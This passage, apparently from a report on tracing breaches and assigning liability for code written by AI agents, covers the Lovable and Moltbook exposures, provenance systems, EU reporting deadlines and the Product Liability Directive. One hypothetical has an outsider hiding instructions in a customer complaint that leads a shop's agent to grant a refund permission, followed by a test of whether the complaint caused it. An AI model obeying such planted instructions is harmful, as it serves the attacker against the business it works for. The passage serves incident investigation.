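Ten minutes before that, Wiz had found the addresses of 29,631 people who had signed up for a future product. According to a news report on LexisNexis, the addresses of more than 6,000 account owners leaked, so most of the people affected were probably on the sign-up list. If Moltbook had counted the affected people after its first fix, it might have missed about five out of six of them.

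Schlicht did not immediately answer reporters' questions, and he does not seem to have blamed anyone in public. Another researcher found the same flaw independently. Nobody appears to have established whether a criminal also found it.

### Lovable changes its explanation

Lovable, a Swedish company, sells a service that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. On 20 April 2026, a user wrote on X that anyone with a free account could read other customers' source code, database credentials and conversations with the AI. According to Sifted, the user's screenshots appeared to confirm part of the claim.

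Lovable first replied that it "did not suffer a data breach" and that its documentation had not made clear what a "public" project was. In a second statement that day, it said it had blocked access to the chats on public projects but accidentally restored it in February while reorganising its permissions. Researchers had reported this through HackerOne, a company that receives and sorts such reports for its clients. Lovable said HackerOne's staff had closed the reports because they thought the access was intended.

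Later that week, Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, wrote that the company's own process for handling reports had been broken and that HackerOne was not to blame: "It's on us." *Lovable's 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes a later Lovable write-up, which explains that HackerOne's staff had been working from outdated documentation that Lovable had given them.

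Lovable did not say in either April statement whether a person or an agent had written the February change, so the case is useful for studying how a firm traces a breach but can't show that AI-written code caused one.

### Which change opened the hole

An investigator usually starts with recent changes. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, cites a tracker of 63 major cloud outages since 2020 and says a change started the vast majority of them.

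Suppose the storage company, whose agents make 4,000 changes a year, discovers in December that customers can open one another's files, which they couldn't do in January. The company installs the version from halfway through the year on a test system and tries to open another customer's file. If the file opens, the harmful change came in the first half of the year; if not, it came in the second. Each test halves the number of changes that could be responsible, so 12 tests are enough to find the one that is. At ten minutes a test, that takes two hours, and the person running the tests doesn't need to read any code.

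The method requires build and deployment records that show what was running on each date, and a working copy of every version. The company also needs a history of its settings, because a complete record of code changes might not have included Moltbook's security hole, which was a database setting. Once the company suspects a particular change, it should remove the change and check that the file no longer opens, then restore the change and check that the file opens again.

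This search identifies the change but not the reason for it. It also fails if the fault appears only under conditions that the test system doesn't reproduce.

### Who made the change, and who exploited it

At the online shop, an agent gave support staff a role that let them send refunds to any card. Suppose a thief then uses that role to steal $20,000. The finance manager might have added the permission herself, perhaps as an accomplice. The agent might have added it by mistake while working under her login. Or an outsider might have steered the agent by hiding instructions in a document it read, such as a customer complaint.

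If the agent uses the finance manager's login, these three possibilities can look identical in the shop's records. To tell them apart, the shop needs to give each agent its own identity that also shows whom it was working for, as Amazon's agents have. The shop also needs a record of the instructions it gave the agent, the whole session (including every document the agent read), and the exact model version. It should keep its own copies, since platforms may delete theirs.

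With those records, the shop can test whether the complaint misled the agent. It gives the same model version the same task 20 times with the complaint and 20 times without it. If the agent adds the permission in 18 of the runs with the complaint and in none of the others, the complaint almost certainly caused the change. An agent's own explanation afterwards is much weaker evidence, since a new session can only guess why the earlier one added the permission.

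Finding the thief is a separate task that depends on access logs, which are less useful if the intruder used stolen credentials. Anyone who copied the credentials exposed at Moltbook could have posted as any agent on the site. Wiz altered a post as a test, and an investigator would have had to distinguish that change from an attack.

Logs can also stop without anybody noticing. When OpenAI split up one of its services in November 2025, it failed to set a value needed to publish customers' audit logs, and the events for some functions disappeared (OpenAI, 2026). A second, unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of log entries. It opened an incident in February 2026, after customers complained. A customer who searched those logs for an intruder in January might have found nothing and wrongly concluded that there was no intruder. The healthcare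 operator's audit stopped in a similar way, and the remedy is similar too. A firm can perform a known action every day and check that it appears in the log.

### What provenance records prove

A provenance record is a tamper-evident record of the identity and process that produced a piece of software. Three widely used systems help firms make and check them.

With in-toto, a firm lists the steps between source code and release and specifies who may carry out each one. Every step produces a signed statement with digital fingerprints of its input and output files. A later check can detect a skipped step or a swapped file.

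SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far an outsider can trust the record of a build, the process that turns source code into a runnable program. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates each build so that whoever started it can't easily forge the record.

With Sigstore, a person or program proves control of a login, receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes, and signs the software. Sigstore then adds an entry to a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

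If the shop used all three, it could prove after the theft that its refund program came from a particular version of the source code and that nobody had swapped the file afterwards. That would rule out a group of suspects, but the shop still wouldn't know whether anybody had understood the change.

SLSA comes closest to proving that a person reviewed a change. It has separate levels for source code, and the highest requires two trusted people to agree to each change. But the evidence of their agreement is still approvals from two accounts, one of which an agent may be using. Like any other sign-off, these approvals can't prove that a person reviewed the change, and none of the other systems can prove it either.

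An account isn't proof of identity either. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A contributor called Jia Tan had spent about two years earning the project's trust and had gained permission to release new versions. A perfect provenance record would have traced the back door to Jia Tan's account, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan is.

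### Who had the duty to prevent it

The party that made a harmful change isn't always the one that should have prevented the harm. The dispute over the Kiro agent at Amazon was partly about this, since whoever set its permissions also contributed to the failure.

Platforms that sell app-building tools often hold their customers responsible for breaches. In the US vulnerability database run by NIST, Lovable disputes a 2025 flaw, arguing that customers accept responsibility for protecting their own apps' data. Semafor describes a site built with Lovable that exposed the email addresses of about 500 people that year. The researcher who reported it said Lovable told him there was no issue.

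The same argument came up again in May 2026. According to the OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), researchers at Red Access found more than 5,000 apps, built with tools such as Lovable and Replit, that exposed company or personal data. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the platforms replied that the owners had chosen public settings, and some complained that Red Access had withheld details they needed to investigate. Zvi, of Red Access, doubted that everyone could learn about security. His mother builds apps with Lovable, and he didn't expect her to think about access roles.

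The platforms' argument is reasonable when an owner deliberately publishes an app, but much weaker when the owner never understood the choice, particularly if the product is meant for people who can't program. To tell which case applies, an investigator needs the contract, the default settings on the day, any warnings the owner saw, and every outside report of the flaw, with its date and the name of whoever closed it.

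Those reports matter most in Lovable's case. Wondrasek dates the faulty change to 3 February, the first report to 22 February, and the fix to 20 April, within two hours of the public post. Lovable could repair the flaw quickly, but a warning took 57 days to reach someone who would act on it. The Stack (2026) notes that Lovable also cited an independently audited SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor assesses whether a service company's controls worked over a past period. Such a report can be accurate and still not cover a change made after that period.

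### One breach and four sets of deadlines

Suppose the storage company confirms at 09:00 on Monday 9 November 2026 that an outsider has opened other customers' files. The outsider got in through a desktop app that the company sells. The company's shares trade in the US, and it has customers in the EU. One of its customers is a European bank.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers cloud services and many other sectors, and national laws put it into effect. A firm must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification.

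The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, including the desktop app. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, well before most of its other requirements. It sets the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for reporting a flaw that attackers are exploiting, but the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, which in this case happens by Tuesday.

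Under DORA, the bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It classifies this one as major at 17:00 on Monday.

In the US, the SEC requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision. Its executives decide on Friday 13 November that the incident is material.

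| Due | Report | Main facts needed | Could a firm that relies on agents supply them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 9 Nov, 21:00 | DORA, first notice | What happened, how the bank found out, why it is major | Yes, if the storage company tells the bank promptly |
| Tue 10 Nov, 09:00 | NIS2 and Cyber Resilience Act, early warnings | Whether someone acted maliciously, which countries may be affected | Only with working access logs |
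| Thu 12 Nov, 09:00 | NIS2 and Cyber Resilience Act, 72-hour reports | Severity, impact, general nature of the flaw, steps taken | Probably, though the count may rise |
| Thu 12 Nov, 21:00 | DORA, interim report | Systems affected, attacker's methods, progress of recovery | Partly, and the bank depends on its supplier |
| Thu 19 Nov | SEC, Form 8-K | Material aspects of the incident and its likely effect on the business | Yes, since finance staff can judge most of this |
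| Tue 24 Nov | Cyber Resilience Act, final report | The flaw, its severity, the fix, anything known about the attacker | The flaw probably, the attacker perhaps not |
| About 12 Dec | NIS2 and DORA, final reports | Root cause and lasting remedies | Probably, if somebody can test the agents' explanation |

None of these rules requires a firm to explain its code within a day, or to name whoever wrote it. The early reports can be incomplete. If the company doesn't yet know a fact that belongs in its SEC filing, it says so there and amends the filing within four business days of finding out.

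The early deadlines are harder to meet because they depend on records from before the breach. An agent can't recover an access log that nobody kept, even if it can read a million lines of code overnight. Without that log, the company couldn't tell whether the only outsider to get in was a well-meaning researcher, in which case the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report an exploited flaw wouldn't normally apply.

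A firm can also miss a reporting deadline because it doesn't know that the reporting period has started. Osika wrote that Lovable's team learned about the incident on X. If a similar firm were subject to NIS2, a regulator might ask whether the firm had become aware of the incident eight weeks earlier, when its contractor closed the first report. A firm that lets an agent sort such reports would face the same question.

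### Microsoft's own engineers needed several days

Firms with many programmers also struggle to explain failures. On 12 November 2026, email and other Microsoft 365 services failed for many customers for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). The outage was not a security breach, but Microsoft still had to work out which change caused it.

Microsoft first blamed its Microsoft 365 outage on an earlier upgrade to network capacity. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the explanation had changed by the company's preliminary report of 15 November. A July update to the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365 contained a defect that had gone unnoticed for over three months. When the defect made one server stop responding, its traffic moved to the next, and within two hours more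 than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version of 20 November, lists three conditions that together exposed the defect: servers out of use for planned maintenance, extra traffic from Teams, and the North American peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal. The preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated problem the day before. In ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026), a Microsoft executive says the lost capacity "had no impact on its own".

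The 12-test search would probably have failed here. Microsoft had tested the July update under load, but mainly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was less severe. A search on those machines might have found no defect in any version. Microsoft's usual methods for reversing a change didn't work quickly either, because the update was months old. Its engineers had to write a new one.

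Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes Microsoft's statement of 13 November that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft was still blaming the capacity upgrade at the time, so the statement is weaker evidence about how the company had produced the July update. Nothing public suggests that AI wrote the update.

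The day after the Microsoft outage began, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departures for more than four hours. Woodruff writes that a flood of connection attempts had destabilised old network equipment, and that days later investigators still hadn't found the root cause. He counts seven organisations with major outages in five days. He believes unread AI-written code will make such failures worse, but concedes that nobody has traced any of these outages to it.

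Microsoft needed about three days to publish a root cause and then revised it, so it would be unfair to expect a firm that relies on agents to find one in three days. But Microsoft had people who could recognise that the first explanation was wrong and write a repair that normal procedures couldn't provide. A firm without such people needs its agents to do both.

### Agents as investigators

Agents may well be able to trace a breach in code nobody has read. Valsorda (2026) argues that AI models now match almost any security researcher at finding flaws. LeadDev reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's team used Claude Opus 4.6 to find over 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software already in use, and newer models are stronger. An agent can also compare 4,000 changes in less time than it takes to assemble a human team.

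Attackers have the same tools. According to figures cited by LeadDev, the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first known exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to four hours in 2024. If the storage company's agents find and fix a flaw within an hour, that may matter more to its customers than whether any employee can explain the code.

Valsorda adds that the bottleneck is now deciding which of the possible flaws are real. A firm with no programmers finds this part hardest, but it doesn't have to take the agent's word for a diagnosis that predicts something staff can observe. If an agent blames one change for exposing the files, anybody can check whether removing that change ends the exposure. A claim that nobody else got in is harder to check, because it depends on the logs being complete.

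A survey for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, suggests that wrong diagnoses are common. The survey covered 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Of these, 81% said their organisation had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and 93% said an AI error had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue.

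Undo benefits if companies worry about debugging, so these figures need caution. "Linked to" may also include cases where the AI played a small part. A company with one wrong diagnosis in a thousand counts the same as a company with fifty, so the 93% is weak evidence of how often agents are wrong. The survey also doesn't compare agents' errors with human errors, such as Microsoft's first explanation, which didn't hold up.

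### Keeping the skill to check a diagnosis

Undo's technology chief, Mark Williamson, told Stokel-Walker that engineers who maintain generated code may never know it in as much detail as the people who would once have written it. LeadDev considers that knowledge already lost and advises firms to study how their systems behave while running and to limit how far any failure can spread. That is sensible for containing a breach, but someone still has to choose what to record before one happens and notice when an agent's explanation doesn't fit the evidence.

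The firm may also have to investigate a breach without its usual agent. If the online shop suspects that an outsider steered the agent, it should revoke the agent's access at once and use a second agent, preferably built on another company's model, that can read copies of the code and logs but can't change anything. The shop should set up the second agent in advance, since staff who are trying to stop a theft are likely to grant too much access.

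The shop's incident rehearsals should include a breach in code nobody has read. Someone plants an access fault in a test copy of the system, switches off the usual agent, and asks staff who got in, what the intruder could reach, and which change let them in. If the staff can't answer within a day, the shop should keep an outside engineer on call and include them in the next rehearsal.

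## Who pays: vendor contracts, negligence and the EU Product Liability Directive

A firm can trace a failure to a single change and still have to argue about who pays for it. Suppose a small company sells a payroll app to other businesses and has coding agents maintain it. One agent changes how the app stores records and treats employee numbers as unique across all businesses, when they are unique only within each one. When two businesses each have an employee number 17, one employee's records overwrite the other's. The test data contain only one business, so every test passes, and nobody reads the change. The company notices the problem after three weeks, but it keeps backups for only two weeks, so every backup contains the damage.

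One of the maker's customers is a cleaning company that bills its clients by the hour from the app's records. It loses €60,000 of income because it can't prove the hours. One of its cleaners loses her pay records and some private files she kept in a personal folder in the app, including receipts for her family's tax return. Replacing the files costs her €400.

### The cleaning company's contract

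The cleaning company's easiest claim against the maker is breach of contract. Few software contracts promise that records will stay intact, but the law adds some terms. In most US states, goods sold by a merchant carry an implied warranty that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. Sellers can disclaim this warranty if they do so conspicuously, which is why so many software terms contain paragraphs in capitals. American courts also disagree about whether software used over the internet counts as goods. In England, a business that supplies a service must normally use reasonable care and skill.

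The maker's standard terms probably also cap what it owes, often at a year's fees. If the cleaning company pays €200 a month, the cap is €2,400, or 4% of its loss.

Courts don't always enforce such caps. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), an English council set its local tax too low and lost £1.3 million because software it had bought overstated its population. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The courts found this cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance. A small supplier with little insurance would have a better argument for its cap.

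### What the AI provider owes the maker

The maker may want its coding agent's provider to share the cost. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents that govern nine coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers independently read the documents and classified their clauses on ownership, liability, data and delegation. The providers consistently let users own the tools' output and make users responsible for whether it is correct and lawful.

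The terms differ in how much risk they pass on to users. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. JetBrains, Replit and Cursor require users to indemnify them, or cover their losses, for certain claims. JetBrains' indemnity extends to claims about the user's outputs, so if the cleaning company sued JetBrains over code that JetBrains' tool had written, the maker might have to pay JetBrains' costs.

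OpenAI indemnifies business customers against some claims, but not if they disabled or ignored its relevant safety features. Such indemnities usually cover claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, so they wouldn't cover losses from corrupted records.

These terms can reasonably be defended. The AI provider has never seen the payroll app's test data and doesn't know how many businesses share the app's database, whereas the maker can test the update on two of those businesses. A provider that had to cover every customer's business losses would also have to charge far more. Treude considers this allocation of responsibility coherent when a person closely supervises the tool, but increasingly strained as agents carry out larger changes alone. The terms depend on users being able to check the output, and a maker with no programmers has accepted that duty even though it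 may be unable to perform it.

A large customer can also negotiate a higher cap than the one in the standard terms, and a contract between the maker and its AI provider can't take away the cleaner's rights.

### Checks that tools require and duties that contracts impose

If the maker's contract requires it to check the agent's work, a court may want to know whether it did. Farrag and Saber examined what evidence would remain. They archived 121 items, 107 of them distinct documents. These included product documentation for four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the controls on the platforms where the agents work, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. For each of nine steps, from assigning a task to deployment, they recorded who may act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

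They sorted the checks in a grid by whether a tool blocks work until the check is done and whether a person performs it. The examples below come from that grid.

| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work stops until the check is done | At GitHub, someone must click to approve before automated workflows run on an agent's change | Cursor's agent approves changes below a set risk level |
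| Work can continue without it | Claude Code's documentation advises people to review changes before merging | Cursor's Bugbot comments on problems it finds |

People can pass a required check without reading. GitHub's control, for example, is on by default but requires only a click. Of the 15 mechanisms for requiring checks that the study tabulated, customers could leave 13 switched off, turn them off or get permission to bypass them.

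Cursor's case is the most relevant to the payroll software maker. Clause 1.4 of its August 2026 terms makes the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion and for the risk of using it. If Cursor's automatic approver had rated the storage change low-risk, the approver would have done that evaluation, and the maker would still have been responsible for it. Farrag and Saber see no contradiction on an ordinary reading of the contract, because someone who delegates a duty usually keeps the responsibility. But the approval looks the same whether a person or the software made the judgement. On 1 September, GitHub announced an optional feature that also lets its reviewing agent approve changes.

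None of the collected documents describes a record showing that the user carried out the check its contract required. GitHub's audit log records that somebody submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented on it. GitHub keeps those entries for 180 days, so even that record could be gone if the cleaning company sued the maker seven months after the update.

The study originally made eight claims that the documentation did not cover some point, and other readers refuted five of them. Two pages that the first author had not cited disproved four, and a later audit overturned the fifth. The claim about missing records is not one of the eight, but Farrag and Saber suggest weighing it against that failure rate.

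Their classification of the checks held up better. A second person, who hadn't seen the first author's answers, agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. Both disagreements concerned one GitHub rule, and the second person was right, because the page meant to support it had never been archived. The authors then found the correct page. They don't claim that the missing records have harmed anyone, and cite no lawsuit that depended on a missing record.

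### Whether shipping unread code is negligent

Someone without a useful contract can sue for negligence. In both US and English law, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. As with the "reasonable steps" British regulators expect of bank managers, a bad result doesn't prove carelessness.

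No published judgment appears to have decided whether a firm is negligent if it ships code that nobody has read. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent, and English judges weigh similar factors less formally. Suppose the storage change had a 1 in 500 chance of corrupting records, and the corruption would cost everyone affected €2 million, giving an expected loss of €4,000. If a competent programmer charged €400 to spend four hours reading the change and caught half of such faults, the review would prevent €2,000 of losses on average, so skipping it looks careless.

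Now suppose the maker first runs the update on a copy of every customer's records, compares the totals before and after, and catches 90% of such faults. The remaining expected loss is €400. Reading the code would then save €200 but still cost €400, so a court could excuse the maker for not reading it. The figures are invented, and courts rarely have such numbers. But the example suggests that leaving code unread is most likely to be negligent when the firm has no adequate substitute for reading it. The cleaning company's strongest allegation is therefore that the maker tested a shared database with only one business in it.

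Industry custom is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two American tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. English courts usually accept a practice that a responsible body of professionals supports, but only if it withstands logical analysis.

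Whether other firms still read their code or have stopped wouldn't by itself decide if the payroll maker was negligent. The maker's own documents may matter more. If it had promised customers that a person reviews every update, or had such a rule and ignored it, the cleaning company would have much better evidence. The AI provider's terms could also hurt the maker, since a warning to check all output shows that the maker knew about the risk.

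### Why lost income is hard to recover

Even if the maker was careless, negligence law rarely compensates a purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor cut the power cable to an English factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal. It got nothing for the other batches it couldn't melt while the power was off, because that loss didn't result from damage to its property.

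The rule exists partly because a single mistake can cost thousands of businesses money, in amounts that nobody could foresee or insure, and partly because businesses can divide such risks by contract. The cleaning company might reply that the maker damaged the company's records and that it lost income as a result, as with the spoiled metal. But English courts have been reluctant to treat data as tangible property, and American courts are divided. English law also makes an exception when a defendant has assumed responsibility for somebody's financial interests, but this is harder to argue if a standard contract disclaims that responsibility.

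In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, says it lost over $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that Delta could claim only under their contract, and expected its liability to be limited to less than $10 million. In May 2025, a judge in the US state of Georgia let Delta proceed with claims that included gross negligence, a more serious form of carelessness that liability caps often don't cover.

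The judge had to assume that Delta's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was negligent. Delta relied on a missing test, alleging that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tried the update on one computer. The cleaning company could make much the same argument without finding out whether anyone had read the code.

### Who can claim under the Directive

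The cleaner has a better route to compensation in the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by their defective products, even if they took every reasonable precaution. It replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet.

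The new rules cover only products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old rules still cover earlier ones. If the maker launched its app in 2024, an ordinary update in 2027 may fall outside the new rules. A substantial modification, such as one that changes the app's purpose and creates a new hazard, would count as a new product. We assume here that the maker launched its app in January 2027.

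Only natural persons can claim, so the cleaning company can't. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about financial losses in discussing the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. The seller of such an agent would be liable under the Directive for harm to people, but not for the money they lost.

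Under the new rules, the cleaner can't claim for data that anyone uses professionally, even if it also has a private use. Her pay records are probably excluded because her employer uses them to run a business, although they are personal data in the everyday sense. If she used the receipts for her family's tax return only privately, they are covered, and she can recover the €400 it cost to replace them. She would have got nothing if the maker had restored them from a backup for free. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the new rules also abolish the €500 that claimants previously had to bear for property damage.

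| Loss | Contract with the maker | Negligence | The Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cleaner's private files | Perhaps, if she accepted the maker's terms herself | Uncertain, because data may not count as property | Yes |
| The cleaner's pay records | Perhaps, on the same condition | Uncertain, for the same reason | Probably not |
| The cleaning company's income | Yes, up to any valid cap | Unlikely | No |

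The cleaner may also have a claim for her pay records under EU data-protection law, which the Directive leaves intact. To win that claim, she would have to show that the maker or her employer had broken that law.

### How the cleaner proves a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A payroll app isn't defective in this sense just because it is slow and ugly, but one that destroys users' private files very probably is. The maker can't avoid liability by warning users that AI wrote the app and that they should keep copies, because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

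The cleaner has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The Directive helps her in two ways. First, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understandable form and to compile new documents from what it holds. A maker that handed over a million lines of code might therefore have to explain the relevant part at its own expense, even though nobody there can read it.

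Second, the court must presume some facts unless the maker disproves them. It presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product doesn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The cleaner's files disappeared after a routine update, which looks like an obvious malfunction. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

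A further presumption applies if technical complexity still makes the cleaner's case excessively difficult to prove. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She must argue that the difficulty exists but doesn't have to prove it. The directive gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of this complexity. The payroll app is ordinary software that an AI system wrote, so the example doesn't quite fit, but a million lines of code that even the maker can't explain should count as complex.

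Businesses worry that courts will apply these presumptions too readily. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them.

### Whether unreadable code helps the maker

In a negligence case, unread code could help the maker a little, because the cleaning company has to prove carelessness and won't find a programmer who doubted the change or a reviewer who ignored a warning. But the company can argue that the maker was careless to release a change nobody had read. It can also ask for the agent's session logs, which may show that the agent detected the problem with staff numbers.

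Under the Directive, it doesn't matter whether the maker was careless, so unread code gives it no such advantage. Unread code also makes a presumption harder for the maker to rebut. Suppose the cleaner's phone, not the app, had deleted the files. A programmer who understood the app could explain why the update never touched the personal folder. A maker without such a programmer could still install the old version, recreate the cleaner's account, run the update and show that the files survive. A maker that had kept neither the old version nor its logs would have little evidence to offer, whether or not it could read the code.

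Most defences don't help the manufacturer either. It can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. It owes the same amount even if a hacker exploited the defect, and its contract with the cleaner can't limit her claim.

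The maker could argue that even the most advanced knowledge available to anyone at the time could not have revealed the defect, whatever its own staff knew. A programmer, another agent or a test with two businesses could have revealed the staff-number fault. As AI tools get better at finding faults, this defence will probably cover fewer of them. Countries may also exclude the defence for some products.

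### Claims against the AI provider and against employers

The Directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, and the cleaner may then claim the full amount from either company. But a coding agent isn't obviously a component of the payroll app. It wrote some of the code but isn't part of the finished product, much as a lathe isn't part of a chair. The code is in the app, but the app's maker ordered it and sells it under its own name. The Directive treats "mere source code" as information, which isn't a product.

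The cleaner could instead argue that the agent is itself a defective product and that the defect caused her to lose her files. This argument seems stronger if the agent had access to the live database and overwrote the records directly. The provider would reply that the maker gave the agent bad instructions, released the agent's work without adequate testing and kept too few backups. No court has yet decided this question under the new rules.

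In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her son, who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against the company, and against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle. Because the case concerned a death, it offers little help to a business that has lost income.

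If the maker pays the cleaner, it can try to recover the money under national law from any other company also liable to her. The ban on limiting liability by contract protects only the injured person, so the AI provider's cap may well still apply to the maker's claim. The cleaner could then recover her full €400 while the maker bears nearly all of it.

An employer that builds its own app may also be liable as a manufacturer. The Directive defines a manufacturer to include anyone who develops a product for their own use, and it covers products that a business puts into service without selling them. If the cleaning company had its own agents write the payroll app and gave it to staff, the cleaner might be able to claim from her employer. Januschewsky, who makes software with Claude Code, thinks a business doesn't become a manufacturer by using software only internally, which is probably right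 for a firm that merely uses a tool it bought.

### Countries that missed the deadline

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries had to have in place by 9 December 2026. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that the deadline also applies to Northern Ireland. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as the first countries to finish. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026, and the law was officially published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. As of 4 December, Austria had a draft but no government bill. In September, the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) listed France, Ireland, Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia and Romania among the countries that had not yet published a draft.

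A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until a country has turned it into national law. If the cleaner lived in a country that was late, she might have to rely on the old law, which judges should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. She might also be able to sue the state for the delay. National laws will still differ after every country has finished, and LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) identifies compensation for non-material harm as one area of difference.

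The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made negligence claims over AI systems easier to prove, through court-ordered disclosure and a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Unlike the product rules, businesses such as the cleaning company could have used it, although a court would have had to decide whether faulty code counted as harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would abandon the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. The cleaning company can therefore rely only on its contract and its country's ordinary negligence law.

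### Insurance exclusions for generative AI

The maker's insurer may not pay. Many US insurers use standard wording from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury cover, and CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work. ISO's definition of generative AI expressly includes systems that create code.

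An insurer could argue that the payroll failure arose out of generative AI because an agent wrote the faulty update. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so the argument might succeed even though the running app contains no AI. The maker would reply that an ordinary program caused the loss. The maker would do better to settle the question with its insurer before buying the policy, because it may not be able to separate agent-written code from the rest after a failure.

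However, ISO's new exclusions may change very little for the payroll losses, because its standard general liability policy already states that electronic data are not tangible property and excludes most losses from corrupted data. The maker needs technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' financial losses from faulty products and services. The wording of these policies varies more. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for professional liability and some other policies that applies to any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. A maker that accepted it could lose its cover for nearly everything its agents write.

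European makers may also have gaps in their insurance. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the new law can expose businesses to claims that their existing policies don't cover, and urges brokers to check those policies now. The payroll maker should ask whether its policy covers customers' lost data, since an older policy may cover only injury and damage to physical things.

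## Cedar: proving what permission code does instead of reading it

The payroll maker's tests all passed because the test data contained only one business. An attempt to prove that no business can change another's records would have failed whatever the test data contained, because a formal proof covers every possible input. Few firms prove anything about their software, mainly because experts once had to write the proofs by hand. One exception is Amazon's Cedar, an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what in an application.

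An application that uses Cedar keeps its permission rules, called policies, separate from the rest of its code. When somebody tries to do something, the application sends Cedar a request that names the person, the action and the thing affected, and Cedar returns "allow" or "deny". AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists StrongDM among the companies that use Cedar in production.

### Three policies and one refund

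Suppose the online shop has three policies:

1. Permit support staff to issue refunds of up to $1,000.
2. Permit finance staff to issue any refund.
3. Forbid refunds to a card other than the one the customer paid with, unless finance staff issue them.

Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and a policy that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. Suppose Ana, a support worker, tries to refund $800 to a new card. Policy 1 permits this, policy 2 doesn't apply to her, and policy 3 forbids it, so Cedar denies the request. It would allow the same refund to the original card. It would deny her a refund of $1,200 to either card, because no policy permits support staff to refund that much.

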